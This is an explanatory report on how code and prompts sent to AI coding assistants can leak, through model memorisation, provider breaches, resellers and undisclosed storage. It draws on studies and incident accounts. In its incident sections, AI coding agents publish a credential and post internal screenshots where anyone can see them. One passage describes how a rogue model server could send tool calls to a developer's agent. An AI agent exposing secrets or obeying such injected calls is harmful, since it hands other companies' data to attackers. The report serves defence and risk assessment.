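Copilot's filter for copied code also focuses on public code. In 2022 it checked suggestions for matches of about 150 characters with public code on GitHub, according to *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). The insurer's private function would not have been in that public code, so the filter would have let it through.

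### The same logic in different words

All of these tests look for matching text, so they can miss a copy of the insurer's pricing method that has renamed variables and rearranged steps. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for copies of this kind. They took functions from the training data of four open models and kept those with logic an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. They gave each model a function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the text before it. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten test inputs and compared the results.

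A function counted as memorised in this sense if the two versions behaved alike on at least 80% of the inputs, their wording differed substantially, and an earlier or otherwise similar model that hadn't had the same training failed the test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified, depending on the model and the programming language. Near-verbatim copies made up another 0.3% to 1.0%. An employer that searched a model's answers for its own lines of code would therefore miss much of what the model had memorised.

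In one set of Python functions, the trained model reproduced 1.6% almost verbatim, while another model, used for comparison, reproduced 1.2%. Most of the apparent copying in that set was therefore either routine code that any good model would write or code that both models had seen earlier.

### Fine-tuning on prompts and answers

A provider that trains on coding sessions usually does so by fine-tuning a model that already works. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested what such a model memorises in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They work at OpenAI but used open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B, which they fine-tuned to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added 64 examples to the training data in which the correct answer also included a four-digit code. In one version the customer's message contained the code, and in the other they blacked it out. After training,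 they measured exposure, a gauge of memorisation, with the code hidden.

With 10,000 possible codes, exposure can't exceed 13.3. When the code had been visible in the message, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the message and had little need to memorize it. Exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the model had to supply the code itself.

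For the insurer, this means the risk depends on whether the prompt reveals the confidential detail. If an agent reads a database password in a configuration file and repeats it in an edit, the password is already in the prompt, and training on the answer may leave little trace of it. But when the developer changes the age limit Copilot suggested from 80 to 75, nothing in the prompt may indicate the right number, so a model trained on the correction has to memorise the new limit, which is also the confidential part.

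The result applies to training that grades only the answer. If a provider also trained its model to predict the prompts, the model would be trained to predict the contents of the configuration file.

A fine-tuned model can leak personal data even when the data appears only in the input of its training examples. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans, a task that didn't require patients' names. They gave a small Llama model the text before each name, plus the name's first letter. It produced the correct name 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning. But the number of different names it got right was 15 both before and after, so most of the increase came from repeating a few names more often.

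Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. They suspect that the surrounding text and whether the name helps with the task matter more. Repetition is a useful warning sign, but it isn't enough to calculate a leak rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In one of their smaller models, moving the same eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. Customers don't know when in training their code appeared, and the researchers warn against treating low readings as a guarantee of privacy.

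### Reinforcement learning

Pappu and colleagues at Google tested whether reinforcement learning is safer than fine-tuning for code completion, using synthetic Python programs. A model fine-tuned directly on the programs memorised 17.6% of them. When they instead used the programs to train a separate reward model, which scores suggestions, and then trained the coding model on its scores, the coding model memorised only 0.9%. The coding model can also memorise the prompts used in reinforcement learning, but it retained fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes through the data.

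Two of their other results are less reassuring. Of the 319 programs the model had memorised after fine-tuning, it retained 43% to 47% after reinforcement learning. Models trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model, memorised 18% to 19.5% of the programs, about the same share as with ordinary fine-tuning. Some providers may use this method, and a record of which suggestions developers accepted or rejected is well suited to it.

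Newer work has found more memorisation in reinforcement learning than its design would suggest. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an open model that repeated some of its reinforcement-learning questions word for word. The probability of the model producing some training questions had risen from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. This extraction technique works on open models, where an attacker controls the hidden text that opens a conversation, but commercial services normally set that text themselves.

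Later training can also make a model recall more of the private data it memorized earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether models could recall 200 real email addresses of employees at Enron, an energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. They then trained the models on unrelated trivia that contained no email addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from recalling 31 of the addresses to 74. They plotted results on made-up addresses for only one model, which never produced any. The experiment covers only one kind of data, but it suggests that a provider can't test a model for leaks once and rely on the result after further training.

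### Amazon's warning of 2023

The best-known claim that a chatbot has given away a company's material comes from Amazon. Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that employees asked on the company's internal Slack whether they could use ChatGPT at work. A company lawyer told them not to share confidential information with it, including code. She wrote that their inputs might become training data for a later version, and that she didn't want its output to resemble Amazon's secrets. According to Gizmodo, she added, "I've already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material".

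She may well have been right about the resemblance, but she didn't identify the material in her message or explain how ChatGPT came to produce it. Pasted code is an unlikely source because the discussion took place the month after ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. OpenAI would have had to collect Amazon's code, train on it and release a new model within weeks.

Simpler explanations are possible. Amazon publishes a lot of code and documentation, which ChatGPT could have learned from the web, and two competent programmers often solve a routine problem in nearly the same way. The person asking may also have supplied the material. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), a study of leaks from chatbots over long conversations, 29% to 53% of the apparent matches with training data were already in the text the attacker had typed. A model can even repeat original prose it never trained on if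 a user asks it to, which is one reason *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) requires a comparison with text the model hasn't seen.

Retellings have made the claim sound firmer than it was. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Amazon Warns Employees Against Sharing Confidential Data with ChatGPT* (2023) refers to outputs that "resembled internal Amazon data", but the lawyer wrote only of "existing material". To prove that pasted code had leaked, Amazon would have had to show that an employee submitted a passage that had never been public and was too unusual to guess, and that ChatGPT later produced it for someone who hadn't typed it in.

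### Why silence proves little

None of the studies described here traces an answer to code that another company had submitted to an assistant. The researchers worked with public code, secrets they had planted, or models they had trained themselves. Samsung's code is not known to have reached anyone outside OpenAI.

This is weak evidence that such leaks don't happen. The insurer never sees the answers its rivals receive, and a rival's developer who got the surcharge rule would probably assume the model had generated it from scratch. Outside researchers can't check either, because providers don't publish the sessions they train on. Training on users' sessions is also fairly new on some services. GitHub's current terms for personal plans took effect only in April 2026. Models can memorise conversations just as they can other training data. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying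 memorisation, had chat histories in its training data and memorised them.

Better evidence that leaks are rare would have to come from the providers. They could plant secrets in the sessions they train on and publish the exposure, as Google's researchers did for Smart Compose. An employer could try something similar by submitting an invented function through a personal account and asking later models for it. A match would be convincing evidence of a leak, but the lack of one would mean little because models seldom reproduce code that appears only once in their training data.

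### A function seen once and a key seen hundreds of times

Suppose two pieces of the insurer's code reach a provider's training data. One is the pricing function, which appeared in a single session. The other is the key for the payment service, which has appeared in hundreds of prompts because agents constantly open the configuration file that contains it.

The key is the more likely of the two to reappear, because it has many copies and often follows standard code for calling the payment service, which any outsider can write. But it has a recognisable format, so the provider's filters have a good chance of removing it first. If they fail, the insurer can cancel the key, which makes the memorised copy worthless.

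The function is much safer if the model has seen it only once. But an agent resends the conversation with every request, and developers often return to important files, leaving many slightly different versions. A provider that removes exact duplicates will keep most of these. Meeus and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise a function's logic when the training data contained several functions with a similar meaning. The code that the insurer's developers work on most may therefore be most at risk.

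If the rates that Meeus and colleagues measured applied to the insurer, a model trained on 1,000 of its important functions could reproduce the logic of 3 to 34 of them in different words. Someone would have to supply the right opening lines, and the rates come from open models, not from any commercial assistant. Even a small chance of reproducing a pricing method may justify keeping its code out of training data.

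## How have stored prompts been exposed?

Outsiders have obtained stored prompts several times from a cache, a log or a storage folder, without needing to extract them from a model. Nobody has traced a model's answer back to code that another company submitted.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline after reports of the problem, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage*.

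OpenAI traced the fault to how its servers fetched user information. The servers kept a copy of this information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database every time. Requests to the cache reused a shared set of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next request that used it. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover reply was the type of data the next request expected, and ChatGPT showed it to the wrong person.

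The bug was in redis-py, a free software library. It became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that time, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else.

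A conversation title reveals little code, but another user might also have seen the first message of a new conversation, which is often where a developer pastes the broken function. Samsung had opened ChatGPT to its chip division nine days earlier, so its fear of disclosure to other users was reasonable.

OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix it and added checks that cached data belongs to the person requesting it. It also improved its logging so it would notice if the problem came back.

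### DeepSeek's open database

The ChatGPT bug showed data to whichever user came next. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made a simpler mistake and left a database accessible on the internet without a password.

Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found an exposed database within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public addresses. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could presumably have altered or deleted the entries as well as read them.

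Services keep logs of their own operation, mainly so that engineers can find faults. Response times and error codes are often enough for that, but DeepSeek's logs also included what users had typed. The entries dated from 6 January, and Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 31 January, so the logs covered less than four weeks. It is unclear how long the database had been open.

DeepSeek closed the database promptly when Wiz reported it. Wiz limited its queries for ethical reasons, and its report doesn't establish whether anyone else had found the database before it did. Given how quickly Wiz found it, users whose keys were in those logs had good reason to replace those keys.

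### Together AI's test samples

Together AI hosts models for customers that include Cursor. On 21 November 2026, the company disclosed in *Security event* (2026) the theft of some prompts that customers had sent in June and July. Faisal (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*.

For routine software testing, Together had saved samples of real requests to three open-weight models. Most came from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. The company kept them in a private folder on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One of Together's AI coding agents, working on a public project called xorl, then published a credential that opened the folder.

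An automated scanner detected the mistake and Together withdrew the change, but an intruder had already used the credential to download the samples. It is unclear how long the credential was public. As with the passwords in Claude Code's permission files, an agent had put a secret where anyone could read it, but this credential gave access to other companies' prompts.

The intruder searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested whether they worked. Five of the credentials were bait that Dragos had planted for its canary study. The company, Together, was still checking whether the samples contained any real credentials or personal information. It says it understands that the samples have since been deleted and has no reason to believe they spread further, but its customers have no obvious way to check either claim.

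Together hired forensic investigators and is working with law enforcement. It has also made four changes:

- It uses credentials that expire quickly or open only what a task needs, and avoids stored keys where it can.
- It checks every proposed code change for credentials.
- It has revised its rules for using coding agents.
- New accounts get zero data retention (ZDR) by default.

Existing customers with sensitive prompts still have to check that setting themselves.

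### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Hackers broke into Fireworks AI, another model host, twice in October 2026. The company has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Cursor and GitHub Copilot have both used Fireworks.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to read secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. At first it reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets or the prompts going to its models. On 9 November, after an outside investigation, it reported that the intruder had also reached billing information and, for a limited number of customers, datasets and unfinished models.

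In the second break-in, the attacker reached Fireworks' research machines on 24 October through a cloud company that hosted them, and got more customer data. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. It replaced credentials, tightened access to its network and storage, and temporarily switched off batch processing and self-service dataset transfers.

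David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, points out that Fireworks has not explained how the attacker got its internal credentials. David also cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents that Notion, Cursor and Uber each trace to Fireworks. Uber's case involved driving-licence data and no prompts.

Notion makes an app for notes and company documents, with a built-in AI chat. It had sent chat transcripts to Fireworks to be sorted into categories for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. The stolen data included some of those transcripts. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected.

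The full extent of the theft took a week to emerge. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about a theft that seemed to involve only invented test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November, but the thieves already had a copy. Fireworks warned on 6 November that customer data might be involved and confirmed the final list on 8 November. Notion wrote to affected customers the next day.

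Most of the transcripts carried no user or workspace name, and they left out the results of tool calls. If the insurer used a similar chat, leaving out those results would help protect its files and databases, whose contents usually arrive as tool results. It would not protect a password or a pricing rule that an employee had typed. By 17 November, Notion had also reported exposed API keys for outside services, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

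Notion has switched off Insights, stopped running open-weight models through Fireworks and announced an audit of its critical suppliers. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes a Notion help page which says that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep the data, but that "data was retained". Fireworks says its model-serving business stores nothing by default and was unaffected. Its update doesn't mention Notion, so the conflict between the two accounts is unresolved.

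### Cursor's coding sessions

The trouble at Fireworks also exposed records from a coding tool. Cursor had been sharing agent traces, which record the steps of a coding session, with Fireworks through a cloud storage folder. Most dated from 2025. They came from users who had Privacy Mode off, which allowed Cursor to train on their sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, describes what happened next:

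1. An attacker obtained the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from the folder.
2. A few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with those, the attacker got into online services that Cursor uses internally.
3. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
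4. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension into Cursor's extension marketplace.

Cursor says the traces affected fewer than 0.05% of users, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. This didn't limit the damage much, because the attacker needed only a handful of credentials to get from old training data into Cursor's own tools.

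Cursor says that nobody using Privacy Mode had prompts or code exposed. Customers have only the company's statement to rely on, but it is plausible because the folder was for sessions that Cursor could train on. Privacy Mode would not have protected a password that a developer emailed to customer support.

If the insurer leaves training switched on, the provider may give a copy of the session to another company, even if no model ever memorises the pricing function. In Cursor's case, thieves obtained such copies in 2026, mostly from sessions about a year old.

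Cursor detected the intruder through its monitoring, but didn't say in its announcement when the copying began. It last saw activity on 1 November and blocked that attempt. It has moved all its model traffic away from Fireworks, replaced the credentials used across its internal systems and started scanning all its code repositories for secrets. Where possible, it has also restricted suppliers' credentials so that they work only from the expected location.

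### Software on the developer's machine

The malicious extension reached developers' own computers. An editor extension adds a tool such as Claude Code to the editor, and developers routinely let extensions update. Cursor's marketplace served the altered copy for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The attacker had replaced only Cursor's cached copy. Anthropic had not published the altered version, and it was never in the public registry from which Cursor takes its extensions.

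Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the laptop that lets an outsider in. Someone with that access might be able to read the insurer's code directly, along with the session records that Claude Code keeps on the laptop. It is not known how many machines the attacker entered.

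Cursor took its marketplace offline and worked with a cloud company to shut down the attacker's server. It checked every other extension before rebuilding the marketplace. It also gave users scripts to check their machines and warned them that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

Agents have also published confidential material with no attacker involved. *PixelLeak*, by researchers at the technology company Glow and dated 29 September 2026, describes how developers asked agents to attach screenshots of their changes for colleagues to review. Many agents posted the images where anyone could open them. The researchers found more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub from over 300 organisations, including a leading AI lab. Some showed secrets and personal data.

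### Second copies and unfamiliar suppliers

DeepSeek's logs, Together's test samples, Notion's Insights transcripts and Cursor's training traces all contained text that the companies had kept for another purpose after answering users' requests. Even the cache behind the ChatGPT bug was a second copy, made for speed.

Such copies seem easier to steal than live traffic. Cursor reports that the attacker never reached its production systems or any live requests, and Fireworks has found no evidence of a leak from its model-serving traffic. Engineers often need to move test and training data between systems or share it with a supplier, and each move creates another way to access it. But the difference may partly reflect which thefts are detected, since a thief who copies prompts in transit leaves fewer traces.

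Whatever Together's ordinary deletion schedule was, the samples were still there to steal because someone had set them aside for testing. An employer that asks only how long a provider keeps prompts could therefore miss the copies that matter most.

Many of Notion's customers had probably never heard of its supplier Fireworks. The second Fireworks break-in started at one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud host that even Notion may not have known about. The data a supplier holds matters more than the number of suppliers. A breach at Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, exposed limited analytics data about some users but no chats, API requests or keys. Mixpanel had only been measuring how people used OpenAI's website for API customers.

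In the recent cases, the thieves mostly wanted credentials. Fireworks links its attackers to a group that resells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that investigators at Mandiant, Google's security company, saw individual victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day.

Customers often learn of an exposure late. Together's notice came almost five months after the earliest of the four main sampling days, so a key in a prompt from 24 June could have stayed in use all that time. OpenRouter links to announcements from three of the model hosts involved in the Dragos findings, but notes that not all the affected hosts have published one, so some customers may find no public notice.

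## Are promises not to store prompts kept?

Cursor's and Notion's customers learned about the stolen data because the companies told them. The customers could hardly have found out for themselves, because a server sends back the same answer whether it then deletes the prompt or keeps it for years.

Asking a provider whether it stores prompts helps only if the person answering knows. Together's engineers had set test samples aside in a separate folder, and a host's security team may keep logs that its sales staff don't know about. Inspecting the servers wouldn't prove deletion either, because an inspection shows only what is on the disks that day. Outsiders can't prove that a provider deleted a prompt, but they can sometimes detect that it kept one.

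### How canary tokens expose a reader

Dragos planted canary tokens in its prompts as bait. One common kind of canary token is an access key for an empty AWS account. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes leaving such keys in fake .env files on decoy servers. When a thief tries one, the owner gets an alert, and the decoy server's records show the thief's network address.

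Another kind is a web link that nobody could guess. Whoever planted it runs the website, so they can see when someone opens the link and from which network. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

If the insurer put a different token in every request and someone used one, the insurer would know which request had leaked, when it was sent and which model it was for, but not which company along the way had leaked it. To find that out, it would have to send many requests by different routes and compare the results.

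Tokens can also raise false alarms. An agent with web access may open a link simply because it is in the prompt. But the agent would normally do that while working on the answer, so a visit three days later needs another explanation.

### Two million baited prompts

Dragos ran this test with nearly two million prompts, a scale few customers could match. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on 19 November 2026. The bait consisted of AWS keys, server names, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. Each secret was sent in exactly one request (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*), so any later use could be traced to a single route.

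The team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model, and several hundred of them ran through systems it could not identify. It found intruders at model hosts, resellers who read their customers' traffic, and an AI lab whose systems opened the planted links. These are separate problems with different implications for promises not to store prompts.

### Attackers inside three model hosts

At least three hosts had intruders, the earliest since mid-July. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Dragos sent the host with the largest breach a couple of hundred AWS keys, one per request, during a few short windows in late October, and that the attacker took every request.

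The host had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, which suggests the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the host's systems. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," so even a host that kept its zero data retention (ZDR) promise would have lost the prompts.

At the other two hosts, the attackers' haul included requests marked ZDR, which they may have copied in transit or found in storage.

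Besides checking whether the keys worked, the attackers listed the account's storage folders, searched the services where AWS customers keep passwords, and tried to create new users, which would have let them back in after the owner cancelled the key. In all, they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Someone working from a single rented server used secrets from two of the hosts, so one attacker had probably broken into both. On 1 November, the attacker in the largest breach started using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, to confirm that keys they already held still worked.

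The hosts were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those as well as the bait. If the insurer's payment key was in one of those requests, the insurer had perhaps a few hours to cancel it. The host couldn't have warned the insurer, because it didn't know the requests had been copied.

Phala, a model host, has since described a theft of this kind. According to Cornelißen, an attacker took over one of its servers, which was handling live requests without its full protections, and could read prompts as the server processed them. The exposure lasted from 21 October to 8 November and affected requests that customers sent through OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model. Dragos hasn't named the three hosts, so it's unclear whether Phala is one of them.

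### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

On an inference marketplace, sellers offer access to models, and each request goes to the cheapest seller. Some sellers listed models at very low prices and turned on request logging, which let them collect users' requests without breaking into anything.

The people Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to Dragos's test servers as the administrator. The same machine then tried several of the planted AWS keys. One of those keys had passed through a router whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

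Cornelißen reports that some of the cheap capacity these sellers offer runs on stolen keys. The prompt then presumably reaches a legitimate provider through somebody else's account, under privacy settings that neither the customer nor the account's owner chose for that prompt. One seller also added about 1,000 hidden tokens (several hundred words) to every prompt.

A coding agent sends such a seller a lot of information. Security Arsenal describes a researcher who put a decoy model server on the internet. Strangers found it and listed it in directories of free models, and a coding agent then sent it data from a real session. The data included the conversation so far, lists of files, folder paths and a list of functions the agent could run on the developer's machine. The researcher took no action, but a dishonest operator could have replied with its own tool calls. In the insurer's case, it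 might have asked the agent to open the configuration file.

According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security also warned in June about data leaks through grey-market "relay services", which resell access to foreign models such as Claude and GPT to developers in mainland China.

It's hard to say how many of these sellers broke a promise. Dragos didn't name the marketplace or give its terms, and sellers had never made a promise to the customers whose router secretly forwarded their prompts.

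### The lab that opened the links

The clearest evidence about storage comes from prompts containing secret links, which Dragos sent to a Chinese AI lab's models. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the links in more than half of these prompts. Marking requests "no data collection" or ZDR (zero data retention) evidently offered no protection, since the systems opened the links in about two-thirds of those requests.

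Dragos didn't name the lab, but Reuters reported on 26 November that Moore had identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

OpenRouter had already named MiniMax in an email to customers. Drawing on accounts of that email, 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that someone opened the links 40 to 130 hours after each request. A filter that checks prompts as they arrive would have opened them at once, so at least the links must have been stored for days.

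According to the email, three hosts, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, told OpenRouter that they had been passing requests for MiniMax's models on to MiniMax. Links in those requests were opened in the same pattern as links in requests that MiniMax handled directly. When researchers ran the same test on the hosts' other models, nobody opened the links, with one exception. If the hosts had been the source of the leak, requests to their other models should have leaked as well.

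*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. A security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked ZDR (zero data retention), stored the links in its logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and network addresses, and had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached anyone else in the requests it checked. It deleted the links and disabled the system on the forwarding routes it had confirmed.

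So MiniMax admits to keeping part of the prompts. According to 송, nobody used the AWS keys planted in the prompts, which supports MiniMax's claim that it kept nothing more. But someone who had the full text and no interest in theft would also have left the keys alone.

Two other observations are harder to explain as an automatic security check. Twenty-four days after one request, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. A program running on another company's cloud also tried to download private code repositories that the prompts mentioned. Dragos saw these download attempts only with MiniMax's models, and The News International reports that they happened after the link visits had stopped on 22 October. MiniMax's statement did not address either observation.

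The Feishu post does not quite prove that someone was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, although The Hacker News treats it as proof because Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link. The security logs that MiniMax admits to keeping presumably held complete links, so the post could have come from them. Even so, someone had passed the link to people, which a malware scanner has no reason to do. If the insurer's developer had pasted in a private link to a shared document, a log of links alone would have been enough to let a stranger read it.

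It is less clear whose promise failed, because MiniMax may never have promised what customers thought it had. According to OpenRouter's email, MiniMax told StreamLake that it had been running content moderation on its endpoint before 22 October and had switched on zero data retention (ZDR) afterwards. It seems that customers had marked their requests ZDR and the hosts had forwarded them to a service where ZDR wasn't on. Novita has attributed its own forwarding to a routing error. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (2026), a blogger's comparison of providers from March, found no public MiniMax equivalent of Anthropic's ZDR.

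### How OpenRouter and the hosts responded

In its email, OpenRouter told each customer how many requests their account had sent to MiniMax's models, which companies had handled them and when. This is more useful than a general warning because the insurer can see which weeks of prompts to search for passwords.

OpenRouter's public statement is vaguer. By 1 December, it still hadn't named the three hosts it had removed, and Cornelißen notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that had intruders. A customer who has left OpenRouter to contract directly with one of the removed hosts would want to know.

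Atlas Cloud stopped sending requests to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models on its platform to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed.

The testing may be the more important change. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run the checks continuously, and it is examining network paths to find hosts that forward prompts to others. The 125 endpoints that lost ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. Until now, the label depended heavily on hosts' own claims. Regular tests would provide some evidence for it, particularly if OpenRouter published the results, including failures.

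### Buying directly from a large provider

Dragos says a direct contract with the company that runs the model carries the smallest exposure available. Its evidence supports the reasoning. Marketplace sellers could read only the prompts routed to them, and hosts could forward to MiniMax only the requests they received. Buying directly removes the sellers and hosts from the chain.

Dragos's results don't show that large providers passed the test. Dragos hasn't published how many prompts went to each company or which companies showed no sign of trouble. Its count of "at least three" breached hosts can't be turned into a rate without the number of hosts tested. Dragos also saw large US providers return to links after a request. One was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has to open web pages, so the first visit is weak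 evidence of storage, but the later ones show that the link stayed in the provider's systems. Dragos hasn't named the provider or reported what terms applied to the request.

Even a request to a familiar brand may pass through more than one company. Outside hosts run Cursor's own models, so a request to one of them is closer to the routed requests in the study than to a direct purchase.

### What a canary cannot detect

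A canary token planted in a prompt raises an alert only if someone uses it, so it misses thieves who leave it alone. It also can't expose a host that breaks its promise by storing every prompt for five years but never opens one. Training on a prompt wouldn't trigger the token either.

Occasional snooping is also easy to miss. Suppose a host's employee reads one prompt in every 10,000. An employer that plants 100 canary tokens has about a 1% chance of having any of them read. Dragos sent two million prompts over 2,000 routes, or 1,000 per route if it spread them evenly, which it probably didn't. That would give about a 10% chance of a prompt being read on any one route, and the employee would still have to use the secret for Dragos to detect it. Canaries work much better against a thief or a machine that takes everything, which is mostly what Dragos found.

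Careful thieves may also learn to recognise bait, because an AWS key that leads to an empty account looks suspicious. Or they could wait until the customer stops watching.

Dragos still advises developers to put canaries in what they send and to treat any use of them as an incident. The insurer might put a fake key in the configuration file that its agents keep opening. An alert would be strong evidence of a leak, but not necessarily at the provider, since malware on a laptop could read the same file. Months without an alert would be only mildly reassuring.

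### Audits, certificates and access logs

Most corporate buyers rely on auditors to check whether these promises are kept. For a SOC 2 report, a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a company describes its system and lists its controls, such as deleting API logs after 30 days, and an independent accountant examines them. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy, the categories that would normally include a retention promise, are optional.

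To test a deletion control, the auditor might read the policy, look at the setting that removes old logs and check a sample of dates. This is better evidence than a promise on the company's website. But the auditor works from the company's own description of its system, and a company is unlikely to list a copy it has forgotten about, such as a folder of test samples. The report may also leave out suppliers, an approach auditors call the carve-out method.

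ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews how well those controls work. The certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly audits. Customers often see only the certificate and a line describing its scope, which may be one product or department. Certification is decent evidence that a company takes security seriously, but it does not show what the company did with any particular prompt.

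Cursor had a SOC 2 Type II report, and an attacker still got from a shared folder into its internal tools. The report could still be accurate, since auditors don't promise that there will be no break-ins. A missing report can still be a warning. The March comparison found no public SOC 2 report or data processing agreement for MiniMax, while Anthropic had both. An employer that insisted on these documents wouldn't have bought from MiniMax directly, but its prompts could still have reached MiniMax if it had used the company's models through an American host.

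Access logs have a narrower use. Anthropic's log of reviewers' access, for example, would help catch a curious employee who used the official route. It would probably not record an intruder who copied traffic as it entered the system, or an engineer who had moved samples elsewhere.

### Remedies for a broken promise

If the insurer catches a provider keeping prompts, it can sue for breach of contract. It has to show that the contract promised deletion, that the provider failed to delete the prompts, and that the failure cost it money. A canary helps prove the breach, but the insurer loses no money when a fake key leaks. The pricing function could be worth millions to a rival, but its theft would probably leave no similar proof of a breach.

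Business software contracts also commonly limit what a customer can recover, by capping the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months and excluding lost profits. If the insurer pays $40 a month for each of 200 developers, its yearly fees are $96,000, and under such a cap it could recover at most that much, even if the leak cost it $5 million in business. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, and courts in some legal systems won't enforce a cap when the supplier's wrongdoing was deliberate. For most customers, the threat to leave is probably more useful than the right to sue. Fireworks lost both Notion's and Cursor's traffic within weeks.

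Regulators can act on a broken privacy promise even when a customer can't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a case against a company that deceives its customers, which can include making a false privacy promise. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had promised users of its photo app that it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company had kept the pictures indefinitely. Everalbum had to delete them and the models it had developed from users' photos. In January 2024 the agency's staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that they too could be liable for breaking privacy commitments to their customers.

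FTC deception cases rarely compensate anyone. For a first deception, the FTC generally gets an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. The agency also chooses which cases to bring, and may not pursue a complaint from one insurer.

European data-protection authorities have stronger powers, but only over personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor may handle personal data only on its customer's instructions, and it remains liable to that customer if a subprocessor it hired fails to meet its data-protection duties. A processor that breaches its own duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice that for breaching the law's basic principles, which include limits on storage. Fines go to the state, but people whose data the company mishandled can claim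 compensation.

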